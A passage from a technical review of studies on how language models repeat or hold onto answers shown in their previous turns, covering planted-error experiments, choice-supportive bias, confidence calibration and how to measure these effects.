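Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove prediction noise, unless the low temperature is itself of interest. Lowering it can turn uncertainty about a single answer into larger differences between questions, because a question with a 51% chance of a right answer then always scores 1 and one with a 49% chance always scores 0. In Miller's example where these chances are evenly spread, this triples the smallest variance that repeated sampling could reach. Lowering the temperature can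 also change the average score, which rises from 67% to 75% in another example. If a model answers without reasoning first and its token probabilities are available, reading them directly avoids both sampling noise and this distortion.

### Ceilings, relative drops and unreadable replies

A model that scores 20% in the fresh condition can lose at most 20 points, however strongly the planted answer influences it. Nam and colleagues test coding on 50 problems that each model had failed at its first attempt, so their accuracy has little room to fall, and they warn against comparing these scores between models.

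Excess repetition also has a ceiling of 1 − P(w | x). If w is the model's own error under greedy decoding, the same input produces the same error, so P(w | x) is already 1 and the ceiling is 0. Gumaan found that deleting a failed call and retrying from the original input gave the most exact repeats of any method in the study.

Dividing the drop by the starting value is a common remedy for floors, but it can reverse a ranking. Suppose one model falls from 70% to 40% and another from 30% to 10%. The first loses more points (30 against 20), but the second loses a larger share of its starting accuracy (67% against 43%). A "drop of 40%" could mean either kind of loss, so the fresh accuracy should be reported with it. Using odds can also change how large a difference looks. When Qu and colleagues showed models the answers of six simulated peers, unanimous wrong answers raised harmful changes by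 47.3 points, and unanimous right answers raised beneficial ones by 18.8 points. The first effect is 2.5 times as large as the second in points, but more than five times as large by the odds ratios from their regression (28.5 and 5.2).

The choice of questions also affects the rate. Kübler and colleagues ran a model ten times on MMLU-Pro, a large multiple-choice test, and removed the questions on which its score never changed. The flip rate between this model and a compressed version of it rose from 20.6% to 31.1%, although neither model had changed. Such filtering reduces the compute needed to detect an effect, but the resulting flip rate can't be compared with one from an unfiltered test.

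Some replies contain no answer that a program can extract. Zhang scores them as wrong. Huang and Zhang exclude them and check whether their main results would keep the same direction if every excluded reply had had the same outcome. *Explore with Memory, Learn without It* counts a wrong reply without an extractable answer as a non-repeat. These rules matter most when the history changes how often a model gives an extractable answer. In the worked example, suppose the 10 errors that do not match the planted answer all lack an extractable answer. Scoring them as wrong gives an accuracy of 40% and a share of identical errors of 83%. Excluding them raises accuracy to 44% and the share of identical errors to 100%.

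In a more drastic case from Zhang's records, OLMo-3-7B got the same 533 of 1,319 mathematics problems right before and after revision, with no flips in either direction. When asked whether to keep or change each answer, the model explicitly chose to keep 869, and the scoring program treated another 432 as kept by default, so the lack of flips does not mean the model was remarkably stable. For Phi-4-reasoning-plus, about half of the first attempts hit the limit on reasoning length before they had finished, so some of its 58 flips may reflect where the reasoning stopped.

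### Persistence in observed conversations

All the measures so far require an experimenter to control the history. Another approach is to let the model answer a series of questions and look for runs of errors. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) generated 100 conversations of 20 turns for each model and dataset, and put similar questions next to each other to keep each conversation on a topic. They marked whether each reply showed a behavior (factual error, refusal or sycophancy).

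They treat the marks as a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the current one. For factual errors, the states are "wrong" and "right", and the measure is the trace of the table of transition probabilities:

trace = P(wrong next | wrong now) + P(right next | right now)

If the next answer doesn't depend on the current one, the trace is 1. Subtracting 1 from the trace gives the error rate after a wrong answer minus the error rate after a right one. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, three open-weight models were wrong 74% of the time after an error and 62% of the time after a right answer, for a trace of 1.13. Most of that 74% comes from the difficulty of the dataset rather than from persistence. The trace was 1.12 on TriviaQA, another factual set, and 1.57 and 1.59 on two sets of requests that models often refuse.

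The trace does not measure whether a model repeats a wrong answer w, because each turn asks a new question and any second error is about something else. It also cannot separate the influence of the history from the effect of similar questions appearing together. Suppose a model cannot see earlier turns. Half of its conversations are on a hard topic, where it errs 68% of the time, and half are on an easy one, where it errs 32% of the time. After an error, the conversation is more likely to be on the hard topic, so the next answer is wrong 56.5% of the time. After a right answer, the next is right 56.5% of the time. The trace is 1.13, the same as on Natural Questions, even though the history has no effect.

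When Simhi and colleagues shuffled the questions, the trace fell to 1.00 and 1.01 on the factual sets and to between 1.04 and 1.12 on the others. They conclude that a coherent topic strengthens the influence of earlier turns. But shuffling also breaks up runs of equally hard questions, so we would expect the same fall if difficulty had produced the pattern. The effect that remains after shuffling is better evidence that earlier turns influence later answers, but there is almost no remaining effect for factual errors.

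They also ran a test on Llama-3.1-8B that holds the question fixed. They drew conversations from a pool of only 200 questions, so that questions repeated, and kept the questions that had appeared after both kinds of reply. For these questions, the two probabilities add up to about 1.03 for factual errors, between 1.05 and 1.17 for refusals, and between 1.13 and 1.20 for sycophancy. This rules out the difficulty of the current question as an explanation. However, the earlier parts of the conversations still differ in more than one reply, and the model made its earlier errors itself, on whatever questions it found hard. Simhi and colleagues accept that their results do not establish causation. In a planted-history experiment, the experimenter decides which conversations contain a wrong answer, so the difficulty of the preceding questions does not affect where the errors fall.

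## How often does a model repeat a wrong answer planted in its previous turn?

The experiments of Nam and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison of the fresh and history conditions. One test uses GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. After two planted copies of a wrong option, three small open-weight models chose that option on 42% to 68% of the questions, and after five copies, on 54% to 91%. In the fresh condition, they would have chosen it on about 20% to 29%. The paper does not state these rates, but they follow from its tables. It mostly reports drops in accuracy, several of them relative to the starting accuracy, which makes them look larger.

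### How the researchers build the conversations

Each planted answer has the form "I think the correct answer is ___", and the user then repeats the question word for word. With N planted copies, the question appears N + 1 times, or six times at N = 5. In the spatial reasoning test, the assistant turns contain only the answer in bold type, with no supporting argument.

On open questions, the researchers plant the model's most common mistake. A model that solves a problem in every sample has no mistake to plant, so in the spatial reasoning test they used a random whole number from 0 to 100 instead. Stronger models therefore received more random numbers and fewer of their own typical mistakes than weaker models did, which complicates comparisons between them.

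### Accuracy on spatial reasoning and coding

The spatial reasoning test has 43 problems from the LiveBench benchmark about the intersections and orientations of shapes. Each model answered each problem 50 times at a temperature of 0.1, both with no history and with two planted copies of a wrong answer.

| Model | Fresh accuracy | After two planted copies | Drop in points | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
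| GPT-4.1 | 45.6% | 16.6% | 29.0 | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.9% | 38.1% | 26.8 | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.6% | 79.3% | 5.3 | 6% |

Nam and colleagues report an average drop of 37%, which is the mean of the three relative drops. In percentage points, the average drop is 20, from 65% to 45%.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost the equivalent of slightly more than two problems out of 43. Sampling each problem 50 times makes the score on these problems more precise, but 43 is still a small number of problems. Claude also had the highest fresh accuracy, so it probably received the most random numbers as planted answers, and a random number may be much easier to reject than a plausible mistake. The small drop is therefore weak evidence that Claude is less influenced by its earlier answers than the other two models are.

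On the 50 coding problems that each model had failed at its first attempt, accuracy fell by an average of 36% after five turns with a wrong program. The paper shows the underlying scores only in a chart and does not say whether the drop is relative or in percentage points. It is more likely relative, because the models could lose an average of 36 points only if their fresh accuracy averaged at least 36%. The 45% drop reported after a wrong suggestion from the user would require at least 45%. Those would be high scores on problems the models had just failed, especially at a temperature of 0.2, where repeated attempts tend to be similar. If fresh accuracy were 20%, a relative drop of 36% would be about 7 points, or three to four of the 50 problems.

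The abstract gives drops of 38% for mathematics and 40% for coding. Each figure averages the drop from planted assistant answers with the drop from wrong user suggestions (37% and 39% in mathematics, 36% and 45% in coding). The mathematics test used two planted copies and the coding test used five, so the similar drops don't show that the two tasks are equally affected.

### From one planted copy to five

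The researchers varied N on six multiple-choice benchmarks: ARC (school science), MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond, and three social reasoning tests (ToMBench, SocialIQA and MotiveBench). The table shows each model's average accuracy across the six.

| Model | Fresh | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 3 | N = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 41.2% | 24.2% | 21.8% | 18.8% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 58.0% | 48.1% | 44.5% | 41.4% | 37.8% |
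| Qwen3 4B | 65.1% | 58.8% | 55.4% | 52.3% | 49.3% |

The paper describes these as drops of 10–42% after one mistake and 24–62% after five, which are again relative. Accuracy fell by 6 to 17 percentage points after one planted copy and by 16 to 25 after five. The abstract's "additional 14+%" between N = 1 and N = 5 is a difference between relative drops. In percentage points, the four extra copies lowered accuracy by another 8 to 10. Gemma lost twice as much accuracy from the first copy as from the next four together, while Qwen3 4B lost more from the next four.

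The averages combine benchmarks with very different losses. After five copies, Qwen3 4B had lost only 2 points each on ARC and MMLU-Pro, but 26 on GPQA and 32 on MotiveBench. Part of the MotiveBench drop may come from its scoring, which counts a problem as solved only if the model answers every sub-question correctly. For example, if each problem has three sub-questions and the model's chances of getting them right are independent, a 17-point drop in accuracy per sub-question, from 88% to 71%, becomes a 32-point drop in problems solved, from 68% to 36%.

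The extra copies also repeat the question and lengthen the conversation, so the wrong answer alone may not explain the growth with N. Nam and colleagues did not run a control that repeats the question with a neutral placeholder in the assistant turns. The drop at N = 1 is the closest estimate of the effect of a single earlier mistake.

### Which wrong answer the models choose

Lower accuracy could mean that a model is repeating the planted answer or that the strange conversation has confused it. A confused model that guessed at random would still score 25% on GPQA. After five copies, Qwen2.5 3B scored 17% and Qwen3 4B scored 15%, which suggests that something was drawing them toward wrong options.

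The paper measures the share of a model's errors on GPQA that match the planted wrong answer. By chance, that share would be a third. Across seven open-weight models, it was 45% to 87% at N = 2, 65% to 94% at N = 5 and 75% to 99% at N = 10. The paper's summary that more than 75% of the errors come from repetition holds for every model only at N = 10.

For three of the models, the paper also gives accuracy on GPQA, so we can turn these shares into repeat rates. At N = 5, Qwen3 4B was wrong on 84.8% of the questions, and 90.5% of its errors matched the planted option, so it repeated the planted answer on about 77% of the questions. In the fresh condition, it was wrong on 59.1%, and a randomly chosen wrong option would match a third of those errors, or about 20% of all answers.

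| Model | Fresh condition (expected) | N = 2 | N = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 29% | 42% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 24% | 46% | 54% |
| Qwen3 4B | 20% | 68% | 77% |

At N = 5, excess repetition was about 62 points for Gemma, 31 for Qwen2.5 and 57 for Qwen3, while their accuracy fell by only 11, 12 and 26 points. Gemma had little accuracy to lose because it scored 14% in the fresh condition. That is below chance, so some of its replies probably contained no readable answer. If so, its fresh rate for the planted option was below 29% and its excess repetition was larger.

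The main strength of this test is that the planted option is chosen at random. A longer conversation or a repeated question might cause more errors, but neither gives the model a reason to prefer the planted option, so the other two wrong options serve as a control within the same conversation. At N = 5, those two options together accounted for under 10% of Qwen3 4B's errors. The planted answer must have caused most of the difference, although the repeated questions may have amplified it. Training can also change the effect. With three wrong answers in the history, Gemma scored 88% on ARC after training on conversations with synthetic errors, and 71% after the same training without them.

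### Correct answers in the history

Nam and colleagues also planted correct answers to 50 GPQA questions and measured the entropy of each model's answers over 50 samples. If p is the share of samples that choose an option, entropy is the sum of −p log₂ p over the four options. It is 0 bits when all samples agree and 2 bits when they are spread evenly. These are the averages over seven models:

| Planted answer | Fresh | N = 2 | N = 5 | N = 10 |
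|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0.89 | 0.47 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Correct | 0.89 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

The models' answers became about equally uniform whether the planted answer was right or wrong. If the models had evaluated the planted answer on its merits, we would expect their answers to converge much more readily on a correct one than on a wrong one. The paper describes the fall in entropy as growing confidence, but this confidence evidently depends little on whether the answer is right.

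Entropy is a poor measure of how strongly a planted error influences a model, because it is 0 both when the model always answers correctly and when it always repeats the error. It is 1 bit when the samples split evenly between the two answers. The paper also gives the temperature for this test as 1.0 in one place and 0.1 in another. At 0.1, a small shift in the underlying probabilities could make nearly all the samples agree. The paper doesn't report accuracy after correct planted answers, which would show whether they fix as many answers as wrong ones spoil.

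*Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) provides some evidence that right and wrong answers both persist. The experiment puts a model's reasoning and answer into the conversation as its previous turn, then gives it advice. When the model had first been wrong, a short note with the correct answer fixed 80.2% of the answers if the previous turn was left out and 23.3% if it was included. When the model had first been right, including the previous turn reduced the effect of a wrong note by 22.3 points. These figures measure resistance to advice, so they don't show how often the model would repeat its answer without any.

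In coding, Nam and colleagues planted rewritten solutions to five problems. The solutions were meant to be correct but to use an unusual method. For example, one replaces a short calculation with a table of all possible inputs. They report that models adopted the planted method 20% of the time when it appeared in five assistant turns. However, 20 is the rounded average count out of 50 attempts in their table, so the rate is about 41%, compared with 5% in the fresh condition. Most of the increase came from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which used the planted method in 213 of 250 attempts. GPT-4.1 used it in 51, all but one of them on the same problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro used it in 40, compared with 36 without the history.

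Two of the five planted programs would not run as printed in the appendix. One has a faulty print statement, and the other calls a function that does not exist. In the example output for the second of these, Claude kept the planted approach but corrected the call.

Answers to questions with no right answer show a similar loss of variety. The researchers planted one of the model's own earlier responses to open-ended user questions and counted the distinct replies in 50 samples. On one set of questions, Gemini's average fell from 49 to 8 with five copies of the response planted, while GPT-4.1's fell only from 48 to 46.

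### Opinions on controversial claims

In the stance test, the researchers asked the three commercial models for a yes or no on 56 controversial claims and twice planted the answer that each model rarely gave. A flip in this test is therefore a repeat of the planted answer. The average flip rate was 28%, compared with 3% in the fresh condition, an excess of about 25 percentage points. The 28% is a share of all responses, unlike the 37% for spatial reasoning.

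Claude Sonnet 4.6 moved the most, from 4% to 40%, although it had lost the least accuracy on spatial reasoning. GPT-4.1 rose from 2% to 21% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 4% to 23%. How strongly a model follows its earlier answer seems to depend on the task, so a single ranking of models is risky. The 56 claims are 28 pairs of opposites, such as whether college athletes should or should not receive salaries, so they provide less independent evidence than 56 unrelated claims would. These questions also have no correct answer, so keeping to an earlier stance is not necessarily a mistake.

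### Random errors and the model's own errors

Planting a random wrong option is a good test of whether a model's earlier answer affects its later one, but it doesn't measure how often real mistakes persist, because those tend to be answers the model was already likely to give.

Testing a model with its own mistakes is closer to ordinary use, but the model would repeat many of them even without seeing them. *Explore with Memory, Learn without It* finds that 47% of wrong answers on a mathematics benchmark match an earlier wrong answer to the same problem, even though the samples are independent. On a set of Python problems, 77% to 78% of failed programs produce exactly the same wrong output as an earlier one. When the conversation included the previous wrong answer without any feedback, the two models repeated it 62.8% of the time on average across three benchmarks. We can't subtract one figure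 from the other, because the independent samples could match any earlier attempt, not just the previous one, but much of the 62.8% may not come from consistency pressure.

Nam and colleagues suggest that the effect is probably stronger when the errors are the model's own, but they did not test this directly. In a separate experiment, they let models attempt each question three times with their own earlier answers visible, and scores rose. On GPQA, Qwen3 4B went from 43% to 51%, then 54%. Nam and colleagues don't say whether a question counts as solved if any attempt so far is right or only if the latest one is. If any success counts, the second attempt corrected about 13% of the wrong first answers. These gains are compatible with the drop after planted errors, because a model's own first answer is often right, and repeating a right answer does no harm.

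Planting the model's most common mistake is a useful compromise because it also works on problems the model usually solves, where accuracy can still fall. But the paper reports only accuracy for these tests, not how often the models make that mistake in either condition, so the results don't measure excess repetition.

Gumaan creates errors by altering correct tool calls in fixed ways, such as leaving out a required argument or making a tool's name plural, and gives every model the same ones. If each model's own mistakes were used instead, those from larger models would be rarer and come from harder questions, so a comparison by size would partly measure question difficulty. The study also replaces the error message after a failed call with a neutral acknowledgment that doesn't say whether the call worked. The failed call followed by this acknowledgment accounts for 83% of the increase in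 the call's log probability, so most of the effect does not depend on what the feedback says.

### Emotion labels in speech

*Do SpeechLMs Hear Their Own Opinions?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to systems that track a speaker's emotions and feed each prediction back into the next prompt. Qwen2-Audio labeled 120 recordings, first with no previous label in the prompt and then with each of six emotion labels. Accuracy fell from 72.5% to 30.4%, and 65.7% of the predictions changed. When the inserted label was wrong, the model repeated it 71% of the time. The 30.4% includes the sixth of cases in which the inserted label was correct; if the model got all of those right, its accuracy after a wrong label was only 16.5%. When the label differed from the model's fresh answer, the model adopted "happy" 5% of the time and "fearful" 98%. However, the label was text in the prompt,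 not an assistant turn, and the effect differed in other models. On 35 recordings from another dataset, adding a previous label to a basic prompt lowered Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy by only 4.5 points. It raised Phi-4-multimodal's accuracy from 46% to 75%, though it also changed 44% of that model's predictions.

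## What changes when a model can see its own first answer?

Kumaran and colleagues avoid implausible planted answers by using the model's own. They ask the model a question, then ask it again with its first answer either visible or replaced by "xx". Their 2025 preprint appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026 as *Competing biases underlie overconfidence and underconfidence in LLMs*. In the preprint, the main model, Google's Gemma 3 12B, changed 32.5% of its answers when they were hidden and 13.1% when they were visible.

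Kumaran and colleagues call this a choice-supportive bias, after people's tendency to see an option more favorably once they have chosen it, or to remember it as better than it was.

### The two prompts

The first prompt asks which of two latitudes is correct for a named city and serves as the fresh condition. The second prompt lets the model change its answer and includes advice from another model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The advice agrees with the first answer, opposes it or is blank. Each kind of advice appears both with the first answer visible and with it hidden, for a total of six conditions.

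In the baseline condition, the model's first answer is hidden and the advice is blank. The model gets no new information about the city, so any change of answer must come from sampling, the wording of the second prompt or the two-turn format. This works like a redraw baseline with a second turn added. The condition with a visible answer and blank advice differs only in the content of the assistant turn, so the two are matched controls.

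The comparison is harder to interpret when the advice opposes the model's first answer, because the effect of seeing that answer is mixed with a strong push to change it, as it is when a user disputes an answer. Gemma followed opposing advice more often than not when its own answer was hidden and its initial confidence was below 0.77, even if the adviser's stated accuracy was 50% on a two-option question, which is no better than a coin toss and should have had no influence.

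### How the researchers measure confidence

Kumaran and colleagues calculate the model's confidence from its scores for the two options instead of asking the model how confident it is. They convert the scores into probabilities with the temperature formula used in sampling. They used 40,000 separate questions to choose a temperature T that makes confidence match accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers with a confidence of 0.8 are right. The best value for Gemma 3 12B was 3.3. If the two scores differ by 5, the confidence is 99% at T = 1 but 82% at T = 3.3. After this adjustment, confidence still differed from accuracy by an average of 0.09.

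Confidence on the second turn still refers to the first answer, even if the model has switched to another. Apart from the rescaling, it is the probability that the model repeats its first answer, so its rise from the first turn to the second is a form of excess repetition. The higher confidence and the less frequent changes of answer therefore reflect the same probabilities, and neither independently confirms the other. Confidence is the more sensitive measure because it also captures shifts in probability that don't change which answer is more probable.

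In a regression across all kinds of advice, making the first answer visible raised Gemma's confidence in it by 0.21. The effect was almost the same with blank advice, where confidence rose by 0.210 from the first turn when the answer was visible and by 0.001 when it was hidden. Asking twice therefore did not by itself make Gemma more confident.

### Changes of answer by kind of advice

The change rates of 32.5% with the first answer hidden and 13.1% with it visible are averages over the three kinds of advice. When Gemma 3 12B could see its first answer, it never changed that answer after blank or agreeing advice, and changed it 39.2% of the time after opposing advice. When the answer was hidden, the model changed 85.0% of its answers after opposing advice and almost none after agreeing advice. For the average to be 32.5%, it must have changed about 12% after blank advice.

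Without any advice, showing the model its first answer lowers the figure from about 12% to zero. Nearly four fifths of the 19-point difference between the averages comes from opposing advice, which the model resisted when it could see its first answer but would otherwise have followed.

The researchers ran the experiment on three more models that could do the task. GPT-4o got 93% of the original questions right, so they made the questions harder by moving the wrong latitude closer to the right one, which lowered its accuracy to 78%. They also used the harder questions for OpenAI's o1-preview.

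| Model | Changed after opposing advice, answer hidden | Changed after opposing advice, answer visible | Average difference over all advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% | 19.4 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% | 16.7 points |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% | 15.3 points |
| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% | 24.5 points |

GPT-4o and Gemma 3 12B have similar average differences, but for different reasons. When given opposing advice, GPT-4o changed its first answer almost as often when the answer was visible as when it was hidden. With blank advice, it changed 35.2% of its hidden answers but only 0.7% of its visible ones, and this gap accounts for three quarters of its average difference. The blank-advice comparison best isolates consistency pressure, and it shows a much larger effect in GPT-4o than in Gemma 3 12B, although GPT-4o's average difference is smaller.

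o1-preview reasons before it answers and still kept its visible answers more often than its hidden ones. It was also less rigid than Gemma 3 12B. Its averages imply that it changed about 9% of its visible answers when the advice was blank or agreed with them, taking the two conditions together. OpenAI does not provide the scores needed to calculate its confidence.

A fifth model, DeepSeek 7B, scored close to chance on the latitude questions, so the researchers gave it a division task instead. On that task, it changed its answer more often after advice that agreed with its first answer (47.2%) than after advice that opposed it (33.7%). The researchers did not analyze the model further because it evidently could not use the advice.

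### Is "xx" a neutral replacement?

In the hidden condition, "xx" replaces the latitude in the model's first answer. The model might treat this as a redaction, a failed reply or a sign that something is wrong with the conversation, and any of these could make it less sure of its next answer. The difference between the visible and hidden conditions would then include the effect of "xx" as well as the effect of seeing the first answer.

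The confidence results suggest this is a bigger concern for some models than others. The table shows how much confidence in the first answer changed between the two turns when the advice was blank.

| Model | Answer hidden | Answer visible | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | +0.001 | +0.210 | 0.209 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −0.079 | +0.144 | 0.223 |
| GPT-4o | −0.154 | +0.136 | 0.290 |

For Gemma 3 12B, the whole difference between the visible and hidden conditions is a rise in the visible condition. For GPT-4o, more than half of the difference is a fall in the hidden condition, so its gain from seeing its answer is 0.136 when measured against its own fresh answers but more than twice that when measured against "xx".

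Something other than the "xx" placeholder may explain the fall. The second prompt invites the model to change its answer, which could lower confidence in both conditions. There is also a selection effect, because the researchers track whichever option the model first preferred, and some of those preferences will have been accidents of the first prompt that do not recur in the second. If either explanation is right, the hidden condition is the proper baseline and 0.290 is the better estimate. A run with a different placeholder, such as "Acknowledged", would help to separate these possibilities. Confidence rose above its first-turn level in all three models, so the effect appears with either baseline, but its size depends on which one is used.

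### A wrong answer to an easy question

Gemma 3 12B might keep a visible answer because it copies the text without considering the question again. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues asked it which of two two-digit numbers is even, a task it always gets right. In one condition, they replaced its answer with the wrong number. Gemma changed 74.5% of these planted answers and 8.8% of its own correct ones.

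Copying cannot be the whole explanation, because a model that copied every visible answer would have changed none of them. But the result is compatible with a constant pull toward the visible answer that the model can overcome when it would otherwise strongly favor a different one. The researchers also fitted a statistical model to Gemma's answers on a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA, and it then predicted Gemma's answers to multiple-choice mathematics problems well. In the statistical model, making the first answer visible multiplies the odds of keeping it by about four. Multiplying the odds by four raises a probability of 60% to 86%, but a probability of 0.1% only to 0.4%. The same pull could therefore preserve many uncertain answers about latitude but hardly any wrong answers about even numbers.

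Gemma changed 74.5% of the planted answers, but the 25.5% it kept are at least as interesting. It never made this mistake in the fresh condition, so the kept answers can't be explained as chance repetition, and each one is a sign of some pressure.

However, the pressure could have come from the advice. Gemma changed 8.8% of its own correct answers on average. If it changed them only after opposing advice, as in the latitude task when its answers were visible, it followed wrong advice about 26% of the time, even though the question was easy and the right answer was visible. Wrong advice that agreed with a planted wrong answer would probably have been even more persuasive.

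If the three kinds of advice count equally, an average of 25.5% could mean that Gemma kept about a quarter of the planted answers in every condition, or that it kept 76.5% when the advice supported the wrong number and none in the other two conditions. Only the blank-advice condition measures how often Gemma keeps a wrong answer just because it is there. The average barely limits that rate, so 25.5% should not be quoted as a repeat rate for planted errors.

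### Facts in the prompt

Another possibility is that models give more weight to what is in the conversation than to what they learned in training. A latitude already in the conversation would then override competing knowledge that the model has to draw from its weights.

In the second follow-up, the researchers invented 400 cities with four-letter names, listed their latitudes in the prompt and asked about those. Gemma 3 12B got 76.0% right, about the same as for real cities. It changed 33.2% of its answers when its first answers were hidden and 17.2% when they were visible, a difference of 16 points compared with 19 for real cities. The preprint's main text reports no significant difference in the size of the bias between invented and real cities, but a caption in the supplement describes the bias as significantly lower for invented ones.

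Most of the effect remained either way, so it can't be explained mainly by the model favoring its prompt over its training. The earlier answer was still easier to use than the list, because it was more recent and already in the required form. To use the list, the model had to find the right entry among 400 and compare it with the options. The experiment doesn't show whether this ease of use explains the advantage of a visible answer.

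### Answers attributed to another model

In the third follow-up, the second prompt told Gemma that the original answer came from another language model of similar size and unknown accuracy. The effect disappeared. Gemma changed 31.3% of the answers when they were hidden and 33.2% when they were visible, a difference that was not statistically significant.

This is the strongest evidence in the study that the model treats its own answer differently from other text. If the model were biased toward any latitude it could see, through copying or anchoring, the bias should have remained when the answer was attributed to another author. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the bias comes from a drive for self-consistency.

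The new prompt changed more than the answer's stated author, though. It included a warning that the source's accuracy was unknown, which is a reason to discount the answer whoever gave it. It also introduced a second outside model as the adviser, so Gemma had to distinguish between two other parties. Testing a prompt that attributed the answer to Gemma but kept the warning would show how much the warning contributed.

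In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) used a different experiment and also found that apparent authorship matters. They took questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, and presented each of the four options in turn as the answer, so three of every four answers were planted errors. The answer appeared in either an assistant turn or the user's message, and the model then judged whether it was correct. The researchers measured confidence as the probability of the token "true", as a percentage the model stated, and as a phrase on a scale from "very low" to "very high".

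Averaged over six open-weight models, confidence in an answer was higher when it appeared in an assistant turn than when it came from the user, by 15.8 percentage points for the token probability, 18.1 for the stated percentage and 26.8 for the phrases. For GPT-5.2, the differences were 7.6, 11.2 and 22.2 points. Since exactly one option is right, a model's confidence in the four options should add up to 100%. Across the three measures, the average total was between 135% and 243% when the options came from the user and between 198% and 315% when they appeared in an assistant turn. The models were overconfident in both cases, but more so about answers that appeared to be their own.

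The prompts asked about "your answer" when the planted answer was in the assistant turn, and about "the answer" when it was in the user's message. Part of the difference in confidence may come from that wording or from the extra turn. The models never answered the question a second time, so the results show greater confidence in a planted answer but not how often a model would repeat it.

### Confidence that the model states

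Stated confidence can be collected from any model, including those whose token probabilities are unavailable, but it may reflect a model's commitment to its answer more than whether the answer is correct. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, asked four models without a reasoning phase for an answer and a confidence rating. A later prompt showed each model its answer and had it choose between giving that answer to a user and replying "I don't know". The models rated their confidence before any mention of this choice.

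He compared the measures by how well they separated two groups of answers. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 1 means that every answer in one group has a higher confidence than every answer in the other. In separating right from wrong answers, token probabilities scored between 0.62 and 0.80, while ratings on a verbal scale scored between 0.53 and 0.65. The verbal ratings were better at predicting which answers the model would later keep than which were right, with a median advantage of 0.13. For token probabilities, the median advantage was 0.02.

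If a model reports more confidence after seeing its own answer, it may be more inclined to keep that answer, with little change in its estimate that the answer is right. Numerical ratings can also hit a ceiling. On one test, Gemma 4 31B rated its confidence at 100 in more than 98% of cases, so a visible answer could not raise those ratings.

Token probabilities are an imperfect alternative once the model can see its earlier answer. Kumaran calculated them when the model first answered, with no earlier answer to copy. On the second turn of the latitude experiment, the same calculation reflects both the model's belief and any tendency to repeat what it sees. The rise of 0.21 shows that Gemma became more likely to give the same answer, but it doesn't identify the reason.

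### When an earlier answer counts as evidence

Kumaran and colleagues describe the bias as irrational because the model gains confidence without learning anything new. That description may be unfair if an earlier answer can be evidence. For example, a person who worked through a problem yesterday and remembers only the result can reasonably trust it more than a quick guess today.

Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, give a precise account of when this holds. They separate the evidence behind a choice from the evidence available when a person later judges it. Let d be the true answer, a the earlier choice and X the later evidence. Then

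P(d | X, a) ∝ P(d | X) × P(a | X, d)

The last factor represents the information that the choice a adds to the later evidence X. If X is identical to the evidence behind the choice, it already determines a, so the factor is the same for every possible d and seeing the choice should change nothing. If X is noisier or partly independent, the choice carries information that X lacks. In one simulation, the later evidence favors neither option, but a rational observer is still about 0.7 confident in the earlier choice because such choices are usually right.

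A language model that answers the latitude question twice has nearly identical evidence both times, because its weights are the same and the city and the two options are still in its input. But the model changed about 12% of its hidden answers when the advice was blank, so it does not process that evidence identically each time. A visible answer therefore carries some information about the first attempt, and it is reasonable for the model to give it some weight.

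But that cannot justify the rise in confidence. Suppose two attempts are each right 76% of the time and their errors are independent, so that the second attempt adds as much evidence as it could. The first answer is then right 91% of the time when they agree and 50% when they disagree. They agree in about 64% of cases, so average confidence in the first answer should still be 76%. Extra evidence can raise confidence on some questions and lower it on others, but average confidence should match the share of first answers that are right. Gemma 3 12B was right about 76% of the time, and its average confidence rose by 0.21. Even if its first-turn confidence had been too low by the full calibration error of 0.09, its average confidence would have ended up at least 0.12 too high.

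A model's choice to keep its answer is easier to defend than its confidence in that answer. If a second attempt is no more accurate than the first, the model loses no accuracy by never changing its answer after blank advice.

After opposing advice, seeing the first answer even brought the models closer to the ideal. If p is the initial confidence and q the adviser's accuracy, confidence after opposing advice should be

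p(1 − q) ÷ [p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q]

For p = 0.8 and q = 0.7, this is 0.63, so the model should keep its answer. With its answer hidden, Gemma 3 12B lowered its confidence by 2.58 times as much as it should have, averaged over all accuracies. At that rate, its confidence in this example would fall to about 0.37 and it would change its answer. Its average confidence after opposing advice was 0.300 below the ideal when the answer was hidden and 0.086 above it when the answer was visible. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 0.338 below and 0.007 above. Seeing the first answer pulled the models toward it, which happened to offset their excessive reaction to advice. A visible answer can therefore distort a model's judgment in one condition even if it improves it in another.

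The comparison with another model's answer is harder to reconcile with the idea that Gemma weighs evidence. By Fleming and Daw's reasoning, another model's answer should be more informative than Gemma's own if the two models are about equally reliable, because the other model is less likely to repeat Gemma's errors. Gemma instead gave weight only to its own answer. The other model's accuracy was stated to be unknown, which may explain part of this, but a model of similar size would be expected to do better than chance.

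People do not always make this distinction. *Post-decision biases reveal a self-consistency principle in perceptual inference* (Luu and Stocker, 2018) had subjects judge whether a set of lines was tilted clockwise or counterclockwise from a reference line, then estimate the exact angle. Their estimates shifted away from the reference line, toward the side they had chosen, as if they took their own judgment for a fact. The shift was nearly the same when a cue told them the correct side and they made no judgment themselves. The two results don't directly conflict, because the subjects knew the cue was always right, whereas Gemma had no such assurance about the other model. Each experiment had only five subjects.

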